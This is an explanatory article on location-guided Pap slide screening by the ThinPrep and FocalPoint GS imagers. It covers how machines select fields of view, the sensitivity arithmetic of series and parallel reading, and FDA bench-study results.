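# Machine-selected fields of view in cervical cytology screening

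## How a slide is screened when a machine chooses the fields

In location-guided screening of cervical (Pap) slides, a machine picks the parts of the slide that a human will look at. The machine, called an imager, scans the whole slide, ranks what it finds and stores the coordinates of the highest-ranked places. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory professional trained to examine cell samples under a microscope, then looks at those places. If none looks abnormal, the laboratory can report the slide as negative even though no one has looked at the rest of it. If any does, the cytotechnologist reviews the entire slide.

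Two product lines work this way in the United States. The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2003, selects 22 fields of view. A field of view is the area visible through the microscope at one position of the stage, and covering a whole ThinPrep slide takes about 120. The FocalPoint GS, from Becton, Dickinson and Company (BD), followed in 2008 and selects up to 10.

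### What a Pap test looks for

A clinician scrapes cells from the cervix, the neck of the womb, and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide and stains them. A cytotechnologist then moves the slide under the microscope field by field, looking for cells that suggest cancer or, more usefully, precancerous changes that a doctor can treat before cancer develops. Typical signs are a nucleus that is too large for its cell, too dark, or ragged in outline. If the cytotechnologist finds such cells, the slide goes to a pathologist, a doctor who makes the diagnosis. If not, the laboratory usually reports it as negative. Establishing whether a woman has precancer requires a biopsy, a sample of tissue. Screening aims to find CIN2+, which is moderate or worse precancer in a biopsy.

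Laboratories report what they see on a standard scale, the Bethesda System. Its main categories are:

- Negative, in full "negative for intraepithelial lesion or malignancy" (NILM).
- ASC-US and ASC-H, atypical squamous cells. Squamous cells are the flat cells that cover the outer cervix. With ASC-US the meaning of the change is undetermined; with ASC-H the reader cannot exclude a high-grade lesion.
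- LSIL, a low-grade squamous intraepithelial lesion, a mild change that often clears up without treatment.
- HSIL, a high-grade lesion, which often turns out to be true precancer.
- AGC, atypical glandular cells, from the tissue that lines the cervical canal.
- Cancer, squamous or glandular.

Older documents use ASCUS for ASC-US and AGUS for AGC. A plus sign means "this category or anything worse", so ASCUS+ covers every abnormal result. The categories counted as worse vary between device labels, so two figures for LSIL+ can describe different sets of slides. In Cytyc's *ThinPrep Imaging System*, the label of the 2003 device, LSIL+ excludes atypical glandular cells. Hologic later absorbed Cytyc, and in its *Operation Summary and Clinical Information*, the label of the successor device, LSIL+ includes them, along with ASC-H.

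For decades, clinicians smeared the cervical scrape directly onto a glass slide. These conventional smears are thick in places and dry unevenly. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009) attributes much of the trouble with early screening machines between 1950 and 1990 to them. In liquid-based cytology, the clinician instead rinses the scrape into a vial of preservative, and a laboratory processor deposits the cells in a nearly single layer, over a smaller area and largely free of blood and debris. This flat, clean layer is pleasant for a human reader and almost essential for a camera. The FDA approved Cytyc's version, ThinPrep, in 1996 and the method that BD now sells as SurePath in 1999.

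### Why people reading whole slides miss things

Some false negatives occur because the scrape missed the lesion and the slide holds no abnormal cells. In others, the abnormal cells are on the slide, but the reader overlooks them or takes them for normal. When an FDA advisory panel considered the first screening machines in 1995, Clinica's *Cervical cytology readers reduce false negatives* put the average false-negative rate of the Pap test at 25%. BD attributes one third of false negatives to errors of screening and interpretation, according to Health Imaging's *FDA grants PMA for BD FocalPoint GS Imaging System*. BD was selling a system meant to reduce those errors, so the figure deserves some caution. Even by BD's figure, two thirds of false negatives have other causes, presumably mostly sampling, and an imager cannot find cells that are not on the slide.

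The remaining third is a search problem. For one of its tests Cytyc collected 33 slides made from the specimens of women with cancer, and some of them held only 5 to 20 cancer cells. Five isolated cells can occupy at most five of the 120 fields. Abnormal slides are also rare. Across the four laboratories in Cytyc's main trial, the prevalence of HSIL or worse ranged from 0.4% to 1.1%. US rules cap manual screening at 100 slides in a working day of at least eight hours. A screener who reads 100 slides in eight hours has just under five minutes for each slide, or about 2.4 seconds for each field, and spends nearly all of that time on normal cells.

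A reader who finds the right cell still has to judge it. In guidance to device makers, the FDA accepts that individuals and laboratories may interpret the same image differently and that some subjectivity is unavoidable. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* (Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani, 2011) lists staff shortages and ergonomic strain as further drawbacks of manual screening. An imager addresses the search for cells but leaves their interpretation to the reader.

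### One slide through the ThinPrep Imaging System

The laboratory must prepare each ThinPrep slide on Cytyc's processor and stain it with Cytyc's stain, and the glass must carry fiducial marks, which are printed reference points. The fixed stain has a technical purpose as well as an obvious commercial one. The imaging algorithm ranks cells and groups of cells by "cellular features and nuclear darkness", and darkness is a poor guide if the stain varies between laboratories.

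A technician loads the slide into a cassette with up to 24 others, then loads up to ten cassettes into the Image Processor, a tabletop scanner. The scanner images the slide, reads its identification number and stores the x and y coordinates of 22 fields in a database. According to Cytyc, the scanner outputs only these locations and does not score the slide or suggest a diagnosis.

The glass slide then moves to a second machine, the Review Scope, a microscope with a motorised stage. The scope reads the slide's number and retrieves the coordinates of the selected fields. The cytotechnologist presses a key to step from field to field, in a mode Cytyc calls Autolocate. As in manual screening, the cytotechnologist looks at the actual cells through a microscope, and only the route across the slide is different.

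If a field seems to contain something abnormal, the cytotechnologist marks it electronically. Any marked field makes a review of the entire cell spot (the patch of cells on the slide) compulsory, and the scope guides this review in a mode called Autoscan. When the review ends, the scope inks the marked places on the glass for the pathologist. If the cytotechnologist marks nothing, Autoscan doesn't start, and the slide is reported as negative based on its 22 fields, with roughly 98 of the 120 fields unexamined.

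The cytotechnologist also uses the selected fields to look for infections and to decide whether the slide holds enough cells to report on, which laboratories call specimen adequacy. Cytyc allows the cytotechnologist to estimate the number of cells by counting them either in the 22 selected fields or in 10 fields across the diameter of the cell spot. The second method takes the cytotechnologist outside the selected fields, but only to count cells.

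In Cytyc's trial, the imager could not read 732 of 10,359 slides (about 7%), most often because of air bubbles, and those slides went to ordinary manual review. A slide that the machine has imaged successfully cannot go through it again, so it gets only one list of 22 fields.

Why 22? The FDA's 2003 summary of the evidence, available in Innolitics' *THINPREP (R) IMAGING SYSTEM*, describes the experiment. Two cytotechnologists read 208 slides on an ordinary microscope and later reread them on the imager with different numbers of fields. The summary gives the abnormal cases that each of them missed:

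| Reader | Whole slide, by hand | 15 fields | 20 fields | 25 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologist A | 3 (of 18) | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Cytotechnologist B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Cytyc settled on 20 fields, then added two more to help with detecting abnormality and judging whether the specimen is adequate. A separate algorithm picks these two for clusters of cells.

This is weak evidence for a number that both generations of the device share. Two readers and 18 abnormal slides are too few to show whether 20 fields and 25 fields perform differently. Oddly, both readers missed more with 25 fields than with 20, even though the coordinates came from one list of the top 30 objects on each slide, so the 25 fields should have included the 20. If they did, the readers must have overlooked on one occasion what they had caught on another, and the experiment measured their inconsistency as well as the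 machine's selection.

According to the FDA's summary, the device's risks to patients are indirect because it does not touch them. If the most significant fields are not among the 22 it selects, a woman with disease may get a negative report, and her diagnosis or treatment may be delayed.

The newer ThinPrep Integrated Imager combines both machines in one microscope at the cytotechnologist's desk. It scans the cell spot in about 90 seconds and presents 22 fields under the same rules for marking and full review. Hologic says the cytotechnologist can read each slide as soon as its scan finishes, or the laboratory can scan a run of slides and read them later. The cytotechnologist again inks the marked places by hand.

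### One slide through the FocalPoint GS

Cytyc's imager ranks places within a slide. BD's also ranks the slides against one another, and most of the differences between the two systems follow from this.

The system works in two phases, according to its user manual (BD, 2022). In the first, the Slide Profiler scans a SurePath slide through 4x and 20x objectives. The software uses more than 100 measured features, with separate algorithms for squamous and glandular abnormalities. According to Pantanowitz and colleagues, it scores each field for single cells, cell groups and thick cell groups, then combines the results into one score for the slide, between 0 and 1. A higher score means an abnormality is more likely.

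The laboratory then closes a batch, which BD calls a print set, and the software ranks its slides and divides them into fifths. Quintile 1 holds the slides with the highest probability of abnormality. A slide's quintile depends on the other slides in the batch, so the same score could fall in quintile 2 in one batch and quintile 3 in another with many referrals.

In the second phase, the cytotechnologist puts the slide on the GS Review Station, a microscope with a motorised stage and a monitor. The station displays the slide's quintile, rank and adequacy information, so the cytotechnologist can know how suspicious the algorithm rated the slide before examining any cells. The monitor also shows black-and-white pictures of the selected fields, which BD intends only for aligning the stage and warns against interpreting. According to Khalbuss and colleagues, the cytotechnologist first views one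 extra field to check the alignment, then examines up to 10 fields. If these show nothing abnormal and the sample is adequate, the slide can be reported as negative. Slides with a possible abnormality or a problem with adequacy need full manual review. So do slides that the Profiler could not process or for which it produced no fields, though a laboratory can rerun some of them.

Some slides reported as negative are screened again. US rules require laboratories to rescreen 10% of negative cases at random. BD's software instead selects slides by score. It designates at least 15% of successfully processed slides for a second look, choosing the highest-scoring among those first reported as negative, and a second cytotechnologist reviews each in full. BD calls this directed quality control. It is a sensible use of the score, because a slide that scored as suspicious but looked negative to a human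 in 10 fields is more worth rereading than one chosen at random. Cytyc's label describes no equivalent.

### Dropping slides or dropping fields

The slide score also allows some slides to skip human review, an option BD calls "No Further Review". When a laboratory uses the Slide Profiler without the GS station, the machine can classify up to 25% of successfully processed slides as so unlikely to be abnormal that no person needs to look at them. The laboratory reports these slides as negative and files them, in the words of Pantanowitz and colleagues, "without human eyes examining the slide". Cytotechnologists still read all the other slides, and the Profiler is not meant for slides that the laboratory has designated as high-risk. In BD's workflow with the GS station, a person starts the review of every successfully processed slide at the Review Station. No Further Review is therefore an option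 of the Profiler used alone, although BD also lists it on its product page for the GS system.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 slides. With the Profiler alone, if it can process all of them, up to 250 get no human reading and people read the rest in full. With either location-guided system, a person sees part of every slide, but sees the whole slide only if a field triggers full review, the machine fails on the slide, or quality control calls it back. No Further Review concentrates the unseen material in the lowest-scoring quarter of the slides, while location guidance spreads it over nearly every slide that ends up negative.

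The two arrangements also fail in different ways. If a diseased slide is placed in the No Further Review group, the error comes from the algorithm alone, because no one reviews the slide. Under location guidance, a diseased slide can be missed because the selected fields contain no abnormal cells, or because the reader judges the abnormal cells in them to be normal. Using a reader does not prevent the first of these errors and introduces the second. But a reader can recognise an abnormality in a slide that a machine might have scored as harmless, provided the selected fields include it.

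The contrast between ThinPrep and the FocalPoint GS is milder. BD's FocalPoint GS shows the reader 10 fields and the slide's rank, and directed quality control follows. Cytyc's ThinPrep system shows 22 fields and no rank. The number of fields is not enough to judge which system is safer, because the two use different slides and algorithms, and 10 well-chosen fields could be better than 22 badly chosen ones.

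### From second reader to first

The first machines on the market rechecked slides after a person had read them. The FDA approved NeoPath's AutoPap 300 QC on September 29, 1995, and Neuromedical Systems' PAPNET on November 8. As late as December 1997, according to CDC's *Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*, laboratories could use either one only on smears already read as negative. PAPNET was a location-guided device of a sort. Laboratories posted their negative smears to a company site, where a computer picked the 128 most abnormal-looking cells on each and people reviewed the enlarged pictures. This cost about $20 a smear, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet*. Pantanowitz and colleagues explain that PAPNET left the US market largely because each extra abnormal case cost too much to find and the logistics were awkward. NeoPath wanted AutoPap to read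 slides first. An FDA panel turned that down in September 1996, and the company came back with data from about 31,500 slides, as The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reported. The FDA approved this use in 1998, allowing up to a quarter of slides to pass unread, and extended the approval to SurePath slides in 2001. BD now sells the machine as the FocalPoint Slide Profiler. Cytyc's ThinPrep Imaging System, listed under June 6 in FDA's *PMA Final Decisions Rendered for June 2003* (2003), used PAPNET's idea of showing a person selected cells, but did so before any full reading and, for most negative slides, in place of one. BD added guided fields to its slide ranking with the FocalPoint GS, whose approval CancerNetwork's *FDA Approves New Imaging System to Enhance Cervical Cancer Detection* (2008) reported that December. The Integrated Imager followed in April 2018. By then, according to Hologic's *FDA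 Approval of ThinPrep Integrated Imager Expands Automated Imaging for Pap Testing* (2018), most ThinPrep tests in the United States were going to large reference laboratories that already had imagers, and the single-desk model was for the smaller laboratories that did not.

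## What narrowing the view can and cannot do, worked out with numbers

Start with a slide that has abnormal cells on it. A location-guided reading ends in the right report if at least one selected field contains an abnormal cell, the cytotechnologist recognises it there, and the full review that follows reaches the right diagnosis. Those chances multiply:

chance of a correct report = L × R × D

L, for location, is the share of abnormal slides whose selected fields contain an abnormal cell. R, for recognition, is the share of those located slides on which the cytotechnologist sees something wrong and triggers full review. D, for diagnosis, is the share of those fully reviewed slides that the laboratory diagnoses correctly.

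A location miss occurs when the selected fields of an abnormal slide contain no abnormal cell. A recognition miss occurs when the fields do contain abnormal cells but the cytotechnologist passes the slide as normal. In an invented example, the imager locates abnormal cells on 95% of abnormal slides (L), the cytotechnologist recognizes them on 90% of those slides (R), and full review then reports 97% of the recognized slides correctly (D). Out of 1,000 abnormal slides, the imager fails to locate abnormal cells on 50, the cytotechnologist passes 95 of the other 950 as normal, and full review goes wrong on about 26 of the remaining 855. That leaves about 829 correct reports, so about 17% of the abnormal slides are lost even though no single step has an error rate above 10%.

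A second person can discover a recognition miss later by returning to the abnormal cell's coordinates, which the imager stored. After a location miss, the imager has stored no coordinates for the abnormal cell, and the slide looks like any normal one on the Review Scope.

L requires only that the fields include some abnormal cell, not the worst one on the slide. The FDA summary on Innolitics describes two slides from women with cancer whose 22 fields contained no cancer cells but many high-grade or atypical glandular cells. Those cells would have been enough to trigger full review, when the grade could be assigned.

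The formula does not account for the few location misses that are caught later. A cytotechnologist may mark a harmless cell on such a slide, and the full review may then find the real lesion. If that happened on one such slide in twenty, two or three of the 50 location misses would be caught. Routine rescreening of negative slides would catch a few more.

### In series and in parallel

The imager and the cytotechnologist work in series, so a failure by either one is enough to clear an abnormal slide. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a negative result ends the sequence, a false negative on one test prevents the next from being used. The imager never calls a slide negative and always presents 22 fields, but a location miss has the same effect, because even the most experienced cytotechnologist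 would pass a slide when the abnormal cells are not in view.

Statisticians call this the AND rule, or "believe the negative". If the two tests err independently, the sensitivity of the pair is the product of the two sensitivities, as *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains. A machine with 95% sensitivity followed by a human with 80% sensitivity gives a combined sensitivity of 76%, lower than either alone.

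In a parallel design, either reader can flag a slide, so the pair misses an abnormal slide only when both readers miss it. With the same figures and independent errors, both miss 5% × 20% = 1% of abnormal slides, and the pair catches 99%. PAPNET came close to this design when used to recheck smears already read as negative. Software for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) is also meant to work in parallel. The radiologist examines the whole film, the software marks suspicious features on a copy, and a feature gets attention if either detects it.

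Parallel reading takes more labour and produces more false alarms. Fanshawe and colleagues give the example of repeating a stool test for bowel cancer that clears 90.1% of healthy people. If a positive result on either test counts, and errors are independent, the pair clears only 81.1%. The labour matters just as much to a laboratory, because a person must read every slide in full and then look at the machine's choices too. Location guidance drops the full reading for most slides, which is why Cytyc's label can allow 200 slides a day on the imager when the limit for manual screening is 100. But without a full reading, if the machine selects no field containing the abnormal cells, the reader cannot recover the miss.

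*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) proposes a measure of how much a mammogram reader's result depends on the software. It is the reader's chance of missing a cancer that the software has missed, minus the chance of missing one that the software has marked. In the paper's illustrative figures, the reader misses 18% of easy cancers without a correct mark and 14% with one, a difference of 4 points. For difficult cancers the figures are 90% and 40%, a difference of 50 points. In location-guided cervical screening, the reader misses practically 100% of the abnormal slides that the imager fails on. If the reader also misses 10% of the slides on which the imager does locate the abnormal cells, the difference is about 90 points. This means that about nine of every ten slides the imager fails on would have been reported correctly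 if it had located the cells.

In their example, 90% of cancers in everyday practice are easy and 10% are difficult, and the software fails on 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. The middle column below gives their results for the whole system. The right-hand column shows the same results recalculated for a reader who sees only what the machine has selected, with everything else unchanged.

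| Share of cancers missed | Reader sees the whole film | Reader sees only selected places |
|---|---|---|
| Software as it stands | 18.9% | 24.5% |
| Ten times fewer failures on easy cancers | 18.7% | 19.6% |
| Ten times fewer failures on difficult cancers | 17.1% | 22.3% |

Improving the software on easy cancers matters much more when the reader sees only the selected fields. A reader who sees the whole film finds those cancers anyway, so the improvement adds almost nothing. Without the rest of the film, the reader can't catch any cancer the machine misses, easy or difficult, and the easy ones are far more common.

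In use, a parallel design may unintentionally become partly a series one. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, cite evidence that some radiologists become worse at finding cancers that the software has not marked.

### How good the reader has to be

Location guidance can improve screening even though, under the AND rule, two tests in series cannot beat the better of them used alone. The imager takes over the search, so the cytotechnologist in the series has a different job from one who reads whole slides. If people recognise an abnormal cell equally well in both arrangements once they are looking at it, guided screening detects more abnormal slides whenever the imager searches better than a person does.

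That condition is hard to test directly. Strigini and colleagues point out that noticing and judging may not be separate steps in a reader's mind, and they do not know how to observe what passes from one to the other. It is easier to measure what whole-slide readers achieve overall. Call that M. If a triggered slide is as likely to end in the right diagnosis as one flagged by a manual screener, D cancels out, and guided screening does better when

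R > M ÷ L

Suppose that full manual screening recognises 80% of abnormal slides and the imager locates 95%. To do better than manual screening, the human must recognise more than 80 ÷ 95 = 84.2% of the located slides. This isn't a demanding target for someone viewing 22 fields instead of 120. If the final review adds a further loss, so that D is 97% in the guided arrangement only, the threshold rises to 86.8%.

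The threshold is sensitive to both inputs. With an imager that locates 90%, the reader must recognise 88.9%. If manual screeners are better than assumed and recognise 90%, the reader must recognise 94.7% with the 95% imager and 100% with the 90% imager. Apart from the lucky escapes, no reader can raise the detection rate of guided screening above L.

*False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* puts published sensitivities for cytology at roughly 30% to 87%, a range wide enough to support almost any conclusion about break-even. This section sets M at 80%, a round number near the 75.6% of abnormal slides that manual readers caught in Cytyc's main trial, where guided readers caught 82.0%. Even a trial of that kind measures only the product of the three factors, so it can't show whether a laboratory needs a better imager or better readers. The result would be 82% if the imager located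 95% of abnormal slides and readers and laboratories got 86% of those right, in which case the readers would need to improve. It would also be 82% if the imager located only 85% and the humans got 96% of those right, and then the imager would be the problem.

Guided screening can also catch more abnormal slides overall and still miss some that manual screening would have caught. With R at 90% and D left out, guided screening catches 855 of 1,000 abnormal slides and manual screening catches 800. If the errors are independent, manual screeners would have caught 40 of the 50 location misses. Guided screening misses those 40 but catches a net 95 more among the slides where the imager located the abnormal cells, so 55 more women get a correct report overall.

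### What 22 fields would catch by luck

An imager that selected its fields at random would still catch some abnormal slides. The proportion it caught would depend on how many of the 120 fields contain something abnormal, and is a baseline for judging the algorithm.

With one abnormal field on the slide, the chance that it falls among 22 random picks is 22 ÷ 120, or 18%. With more, it is easier to calculate the chance that all of them escape. For five abnormal fields, the first lies among the 98 unselected fields with probability 98/120, the second with probability 97/119, and so on:

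98/120 × 97/119 × 96/118 × 95/117 × 94/116 = 0.356

So random selection misses such a slide 36% of the time. The table gives other cases, with a column for a machine that shows 10 fields.

| Abnormal fields on the slide | Caught by 22 random fields | Caught by 10 random fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% |
| 2 | 33% | 16% |
| 5 | 64% | 36% |
| 10 | 88% | 60% |
| 20 | 99% | 85% |

The 10-field column is based on a slide of 120 fields, Cytyc's figure for ThinPrep, so it is only a rough guide to the FocalPoint GS. Still, a system that shows 10 fields depends more on its algorithm than one that shows 22.

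The algorithm's contribution is the difference between the imager's location rate and the rate expected from randomly chosen fields. If an imager located 95% of slides with a single abnormal field, the algorithm would be adding 77 percentage points. On slides with 20 abnormal fields, a 95% rate would be worse than random selection. A high location rate in a study of slides with many abnormal cells is therefore almost no evidence of how well the algorithm works. Testing the algorithm requires slides with few abnormal fields, such as one, two or five.

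Another way to compare an imager with chance is to count how many of its 22 fields look abnormal. In a test reported in the FDA summary, 50 abnormal slides averaged 18.9 abnormal fields out of the 22. Random selection would match that only if the slides averaged about 103 abnormal fields out of 120. That seems unlikely, so the algorithm was probably picking abnormal fields more often than chance would. How much more often depends on how many abnormal fields the whole slides contained.

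The baseline assumes that abnormal fields are located independently of one another and that each contains one abnormal group of cells. Cells that stick together break the second assumption. If ten abnormal cells are scattered over ten fields, random selection has an 88% chance of including at least one, but if all ten are in one clump, the chance is 18%. A clump may be easier for the algorithm to spot, and Cytyc reserves two of its 22 fields for clusters, presumably with that in mind.

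L also depends on the algorithm, and a newer one may do better on the same slides. *Robust whole slide image analysis for cervical cancer screening using deep learning* compared, on 58 positive slides, the ThinPrep imager's 22 fields with the 20 small regions that the study's own software ranked highest. Three cytopathologists judged both selections, and the new software had the higher true-positive rate. That result concerns how many of the suggested places held abnormal cells, whereas L depends only on whether at least one did.

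### When machine and reader fail on the same slides

Multiplying L by R is exact if R means recognition on the slides that the imager located. If someone measures the two separately, perhaps by testing readers on a mixed set of abnormal slides, multiplying the results assumes independence. *Aggregating multiple test results* notes that medical researchers often assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics, and that manufacturers typically don't report how far one test's errors depend on another's.

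The stool-test data in Fanshawe and colleagues show how badly the assumption of independent errors can fail. One test found nine of ten bowel cancers. Under that assumption, two tests together would find 99%. The pair found 90%, because the second test also missed the cancer that the first had missed. Ten cancers is a very small sample, but the mechanism is general, since whatever makes a case hard to detect the first time is usually still present the second time.

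On a cervical slide, the obvious candidate is scarcity. When there are few abnormal cells, the imager is less likely to select one, and the reader is less likely to notice one in the selection. Suppose a reader recognises any single abnormal field 60% of the time, independently of the others. One abnormal field in the selection gives a 60% chance of a trigger, two give 84% and three give 94%. A better algorithm therefore raises R along with L. Some abnormal cells can also be hard for both the imager and the reader to detect. The imager ranks partly by nuclear darkness, so it may rank a small or pale abnormal nucleus low, and a person may overlook it too.

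To see how this changes the arithmetic, we can divide 1,000 abnormal slides into 800 easy ones and 200 hard ones. The figures are invented, but their averages match those used above.

| | 800 easy slides | 200 hard slides | All slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imager locates | 99% | 79% | 95% |
| Reader recognises if located | 98% | 58% | 90% |
| Manual screening of the whole slide catches | 90% | 40% | 80% |

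Multiplying the averages predicts that guided screening catches 855 slides, but working through each group separately gives 868. The series arrangement does slightly better than the averages predict because the imager's failures fall mostly on hard slides, many of which the reader would have missed anyway. Had the imager located all 50 of its misses, the reader would still have passed about 18 of them as normal, compared with 5 if the errors were independent. In a parallel design, where a slide is missed only if both the machine and the reader miss it, correlated errors lower sensitivity. If the machine misses 5% and the reader misses 10%, both would miss the same slide 0.5% of the time under independence, but with these two groups they do so 1.8% of the time. One covariance term, a measure of how far the two sets of errors overlap, accounts for both changes. *Estimation of the sensitivity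 and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a gut infection in sheep, gives the formulas, in which the term is added to sensitivity in series and subtracted from it in parallel.

The 868 is an average, and few of those catches come from the hard group. Guided screening catches 46% of the hard slides, against 40% for manual screening, so more than half are still reported as negative. Measured sensitivity also depends on the mix of slides. In the mammography example, the same reader and software miss 23.5% of cancers in a trial where a fifth of the cancers are difficult, and 18.9% in practice, where a tenth are. Applying a sensitivity figure from a specially assembled set of slides to routine screening therefore requires knowing how hard those slides were.

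Correlation also changes how many women gain and how many lose. If the misses were independent, manual screening would have caught 40 of the 50 location misses. With the two groups in the table, it would have caught only 24, because 42 of the 50 are hard slides that people mostly miss too.

The imager could instead fail on slides that people find easy. A person judges a nucleus by its size and outline as well as its darkness, and might pick out a pale, ragged one that the algorithm had ranked low. Suppose manual screening caught 90% of the 200 slides that are hard for the imager and 77.5% of the rest, which is again 80% overall. It would then have caught 44 of the 50 location misses. Alberdi and colleagues argue that average failure rates can mislead for this reason, and that it matters more how often the software fails on the cases that the unaided reader would miss. In mammography, software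 that misses different cases from the radiologist is useful because each can catch what the other misses, but in location-guided screening the same difference means that the screener is never shown cells a person would have recognised.

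## What the selected fields contain

A bench study can restrict the reader to the selected fields. This removes the final diagnosis from the three-factor chain and leaves location and recognition. Cytyc and Hologic ran several such studies for the FDA, and these come closest to showing directly what the imager presents to a reader. All were small, and all drew their abnormal slides from women or specimens with a known diagnosis.

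### Thirty-three cancers

Cytyc made 33 slides from leftover cervical specimens of women with biopsy-confirmed cancer. A cytopathologist, a pathologist who specialises in cell samples, examined each whole slide through an eyepiece grid and counted the cancer cells. According to Cytyc's *Imaging System*, the device's label, some slides held 5 to 20 cancer cells and others more than 20. The cytopathologist found 22 squamous cancers, 10 glandular cancers and one adenocarcinoma in situ (AIS), a precancer of the glandular tissue. The imager then scanned the slides. A cytotechnologist examined only the 22 selected fields on each and recorded every abnormal cell. Finally, the same cytopathologist read those fields without access to the original counts.

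The cytotechnologist found something abnormal in the fields of all 33 slides, so every slide would have gone to full review. According to the table in the FDA summary on Innolitics, the cytotechnologist recorded cancer or AIS on 26 slides and something milder on the other seven, while the cytopathologist recorded cancer or AIS on 31. The cytopathologist saw cancer or AIS in the fields of all 22 squamous cancers, but the cytotechnologist graded four of them as HSIL, a less severe lesion. Those four would still have gone to full review, because HSIL also triggers it.

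The two slides mentioned earlier, which had no cancer cells in their fields, were both from glandular cancers. One had 45 HSIL cells and the other had 17 atypical glandular cells.

No misses in 33 slides is a good result, but the true miss rate could still be high enough to matter. If the imager and the reader together missed 8.7% of such slides, they would get through 33 without a miss about one time in twenty. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the miss rate is therefore 8.7%, and the upper limit of the two-sided interval is 10.6%.

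Even that limit applies only to slides like these, and Cytyc's choice of slides favored the machine in several ways. Screening is mainly meant to find precancer, but these slides were from cancers. The cytopathologist found at least five cancer cells on every slide, so the set left out cancers that had shed fewer. It also contained no normal slides, and a reader counting abnormal cells on one cancer after another has little reason to call anything normal.

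The slides with 5 to 20 cancer cells may also have been easier than that count suggests. The cytopathologist counted only the cancer cells on the whole slide, and nobody counted the precancerous cells around them, any of which could trigger full review. These could be numerous, as on the slide with 45 HSIL cells in its selected fields. The slides with more than 20 cancer cells hardly tested the algorithm, because random selection would find an abnormal field 99% of the time on a slide whose cells lay in 20 different fields. Cytyc did not publish how many of the 33 slides were in each group. If 11 had 5 to 20 cancer cells, the upper limit for that group alone would be 24%.

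Hologic's newer Genius system, which shows readers digital images of selected objects, was tested in a similar study. Innolitics lists 30 abnormal slides and 810 evaluations, or 27 per slide, with abnormal objects presented in 100% of them. Repeated evaluation shows whether the result is stable, but the sample is still 30 slides, and with no misses in 30 the upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 9.5%.

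### How much of the selection looks abnormal

A single abnormal field is enough to trigger full review of a slide. The number of the 22 fields that look abnormal is in some ways more useful to know, because it shows how many a reader can overlook before missing an abnormal slide. In the 50-slide study where the average was 18.9, the count ranged from 4 to 22, so the cytotechnologist had at least four chances to catch each slide.

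Hologic's study of the Integrated Imager covers more kinds of slide. Three cytotechnologists read 260 slides from ThinPrep specimens for which a panel of pathologists had already set an adjudicated diagnosis. They read each slide three times on the same Integrated Imager, at least 14 days apart, and did the same on the older ThinPrep Imaging System. They saw only the 22 fields, with no full review of the slide, and no pathologist took part in the readings. For each reading, Hologic recorded the worst diagnosis in the fields and the number of abnormal fields.

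The table gives the median number of abnormal fields and the share of readings in which the cytotechnologist found none. Hologic reported percentages without the number of slides they were based on. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of readings if each slide was read three times in total on each imager, and the resulting slide counts, plus 10 unsatisfactory slides, add up to 260. Three readings per slide, instead of nine, suggests that the three cytotechnologists divided the slides among themselves.

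| Adjudicated diagnosis | Slides (worked out) | Older imager: median abnormal fields | Older imager: readings with none | Integrated Imager: median abnormal fields | Integrated Imager: readings with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 10 | 22 | 0% | 22 | 0% |
| HSIL | 50 | 20 | 2.0% | 20 | 2.7% |
| LSIL | 50 | 14 | 2.8% | 15 | 4.0% |
| ASC-H | 10 | 11.5 | 6.7% | 14 | 0% |
| ASC-US | 20 | 6 | 25.0% | 7 | 28.1% |
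| Atypical glandular cells | 10 | 2 | 35.7% | 2 | 44.4% |
| Negative | 100 | 0 | 70.4% | 0 | 78.4% |

A reader would have to overlook 20 abnormal fields to pass a typical HSIL slide as normal, but only two to pass a typical glandular slide. If the reader recognises each abnormal field 60% of the time, as in the previous section's example, the chance of a trigger is 84% with two fields, and a miss is practically impossible with 20.

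The HSIL row is the most reassuring in the table for screening. Its 2.0% is three readings out of 150, which may be one slide that came up blank all three times or three slides that came up blank once each. A slide that is always blank suggests that the imager never selects its abnormal cells, while slides that are blank only once suggest that a reader was inattentive on the day. The pooled percentages fit either explanation. The 0% for cancer is weaker evidence than it looks, because 30 readings of 10 slides leave an upper limit of 26% for cancers as a group.

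The cytotechnologists were much worse at grading abnormalities than at detecting them. They found an abnormal field in every reading of the cancer slides, but on the older imager only 46.7% of readings included a field that the reader called cancer. For HSIL slides, 77.3% of readings included a field that the reader called HSIL or worse. The 33 cancers showed the same pattern, which supports the system's design, since the reader only has to suspect an abnormality at the first look.

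### What a reading with no abnormal field can mean

A blank reading of an abnormal slide can be a location miss, in which the imager selects no field containing the abnormal cells, or a recognition miss, in which the reader sees the cells but does not recognize them as abnormal. Hologic's percentages combine the two, so the 25.0% for ASC-US could come entirely from the imager, entirely from the readers, or from both. Only a second review of the blank readings could separate location misses from recognition misses.

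ASC-US is a doubtful category by definition, so a reader can look at the same cells as the panel and reasonably call them normal. Some of the blank readings may therefore also be disagreements about borderline cases, which no algorithm can remove.

False alarms affect the figure in the opposite direction. On the older imager, cytotechnologists marked at least one field as abnormal in about 30% of readings of negative slides. They presumably did the same on some abnormal slides whose real lesion they never saw, and Hologic counted those readings as abnormal. If the false-alarm rate was the same on glandular slides, 70.4% of the readings that missed the lesion would have had no field marked abnormal. Since 35.7% of all glandular readings had none, the lesion would have been missed in about half of them (35.7% ÷ 70.4% = 50.7%). In the same study, only 51.9% of glandular readings included a field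 that the reader called atypical glandular or worse, which is consistent with that estimate.

In practice these slides would still go to full review. A laboratory that trained its staff to raise fewer false alarms would lose some of those chance detections.

Cytyc's earlier studies measured how well repeated readings of the same slides agreed. One cytotechnologist read 87 slides after each of three passes through one imager, and the diagnoses agreed with a kappa of 0.85. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect. It was 0.87 with three different imagers and 0.69 with three different cytotechnologists, close to the 0.72 for three cytotechnologists reading by hand. The studies are small and their intervals overlap, but they suggest that changing the cytotechnologist affects agreement more than changing the imager.

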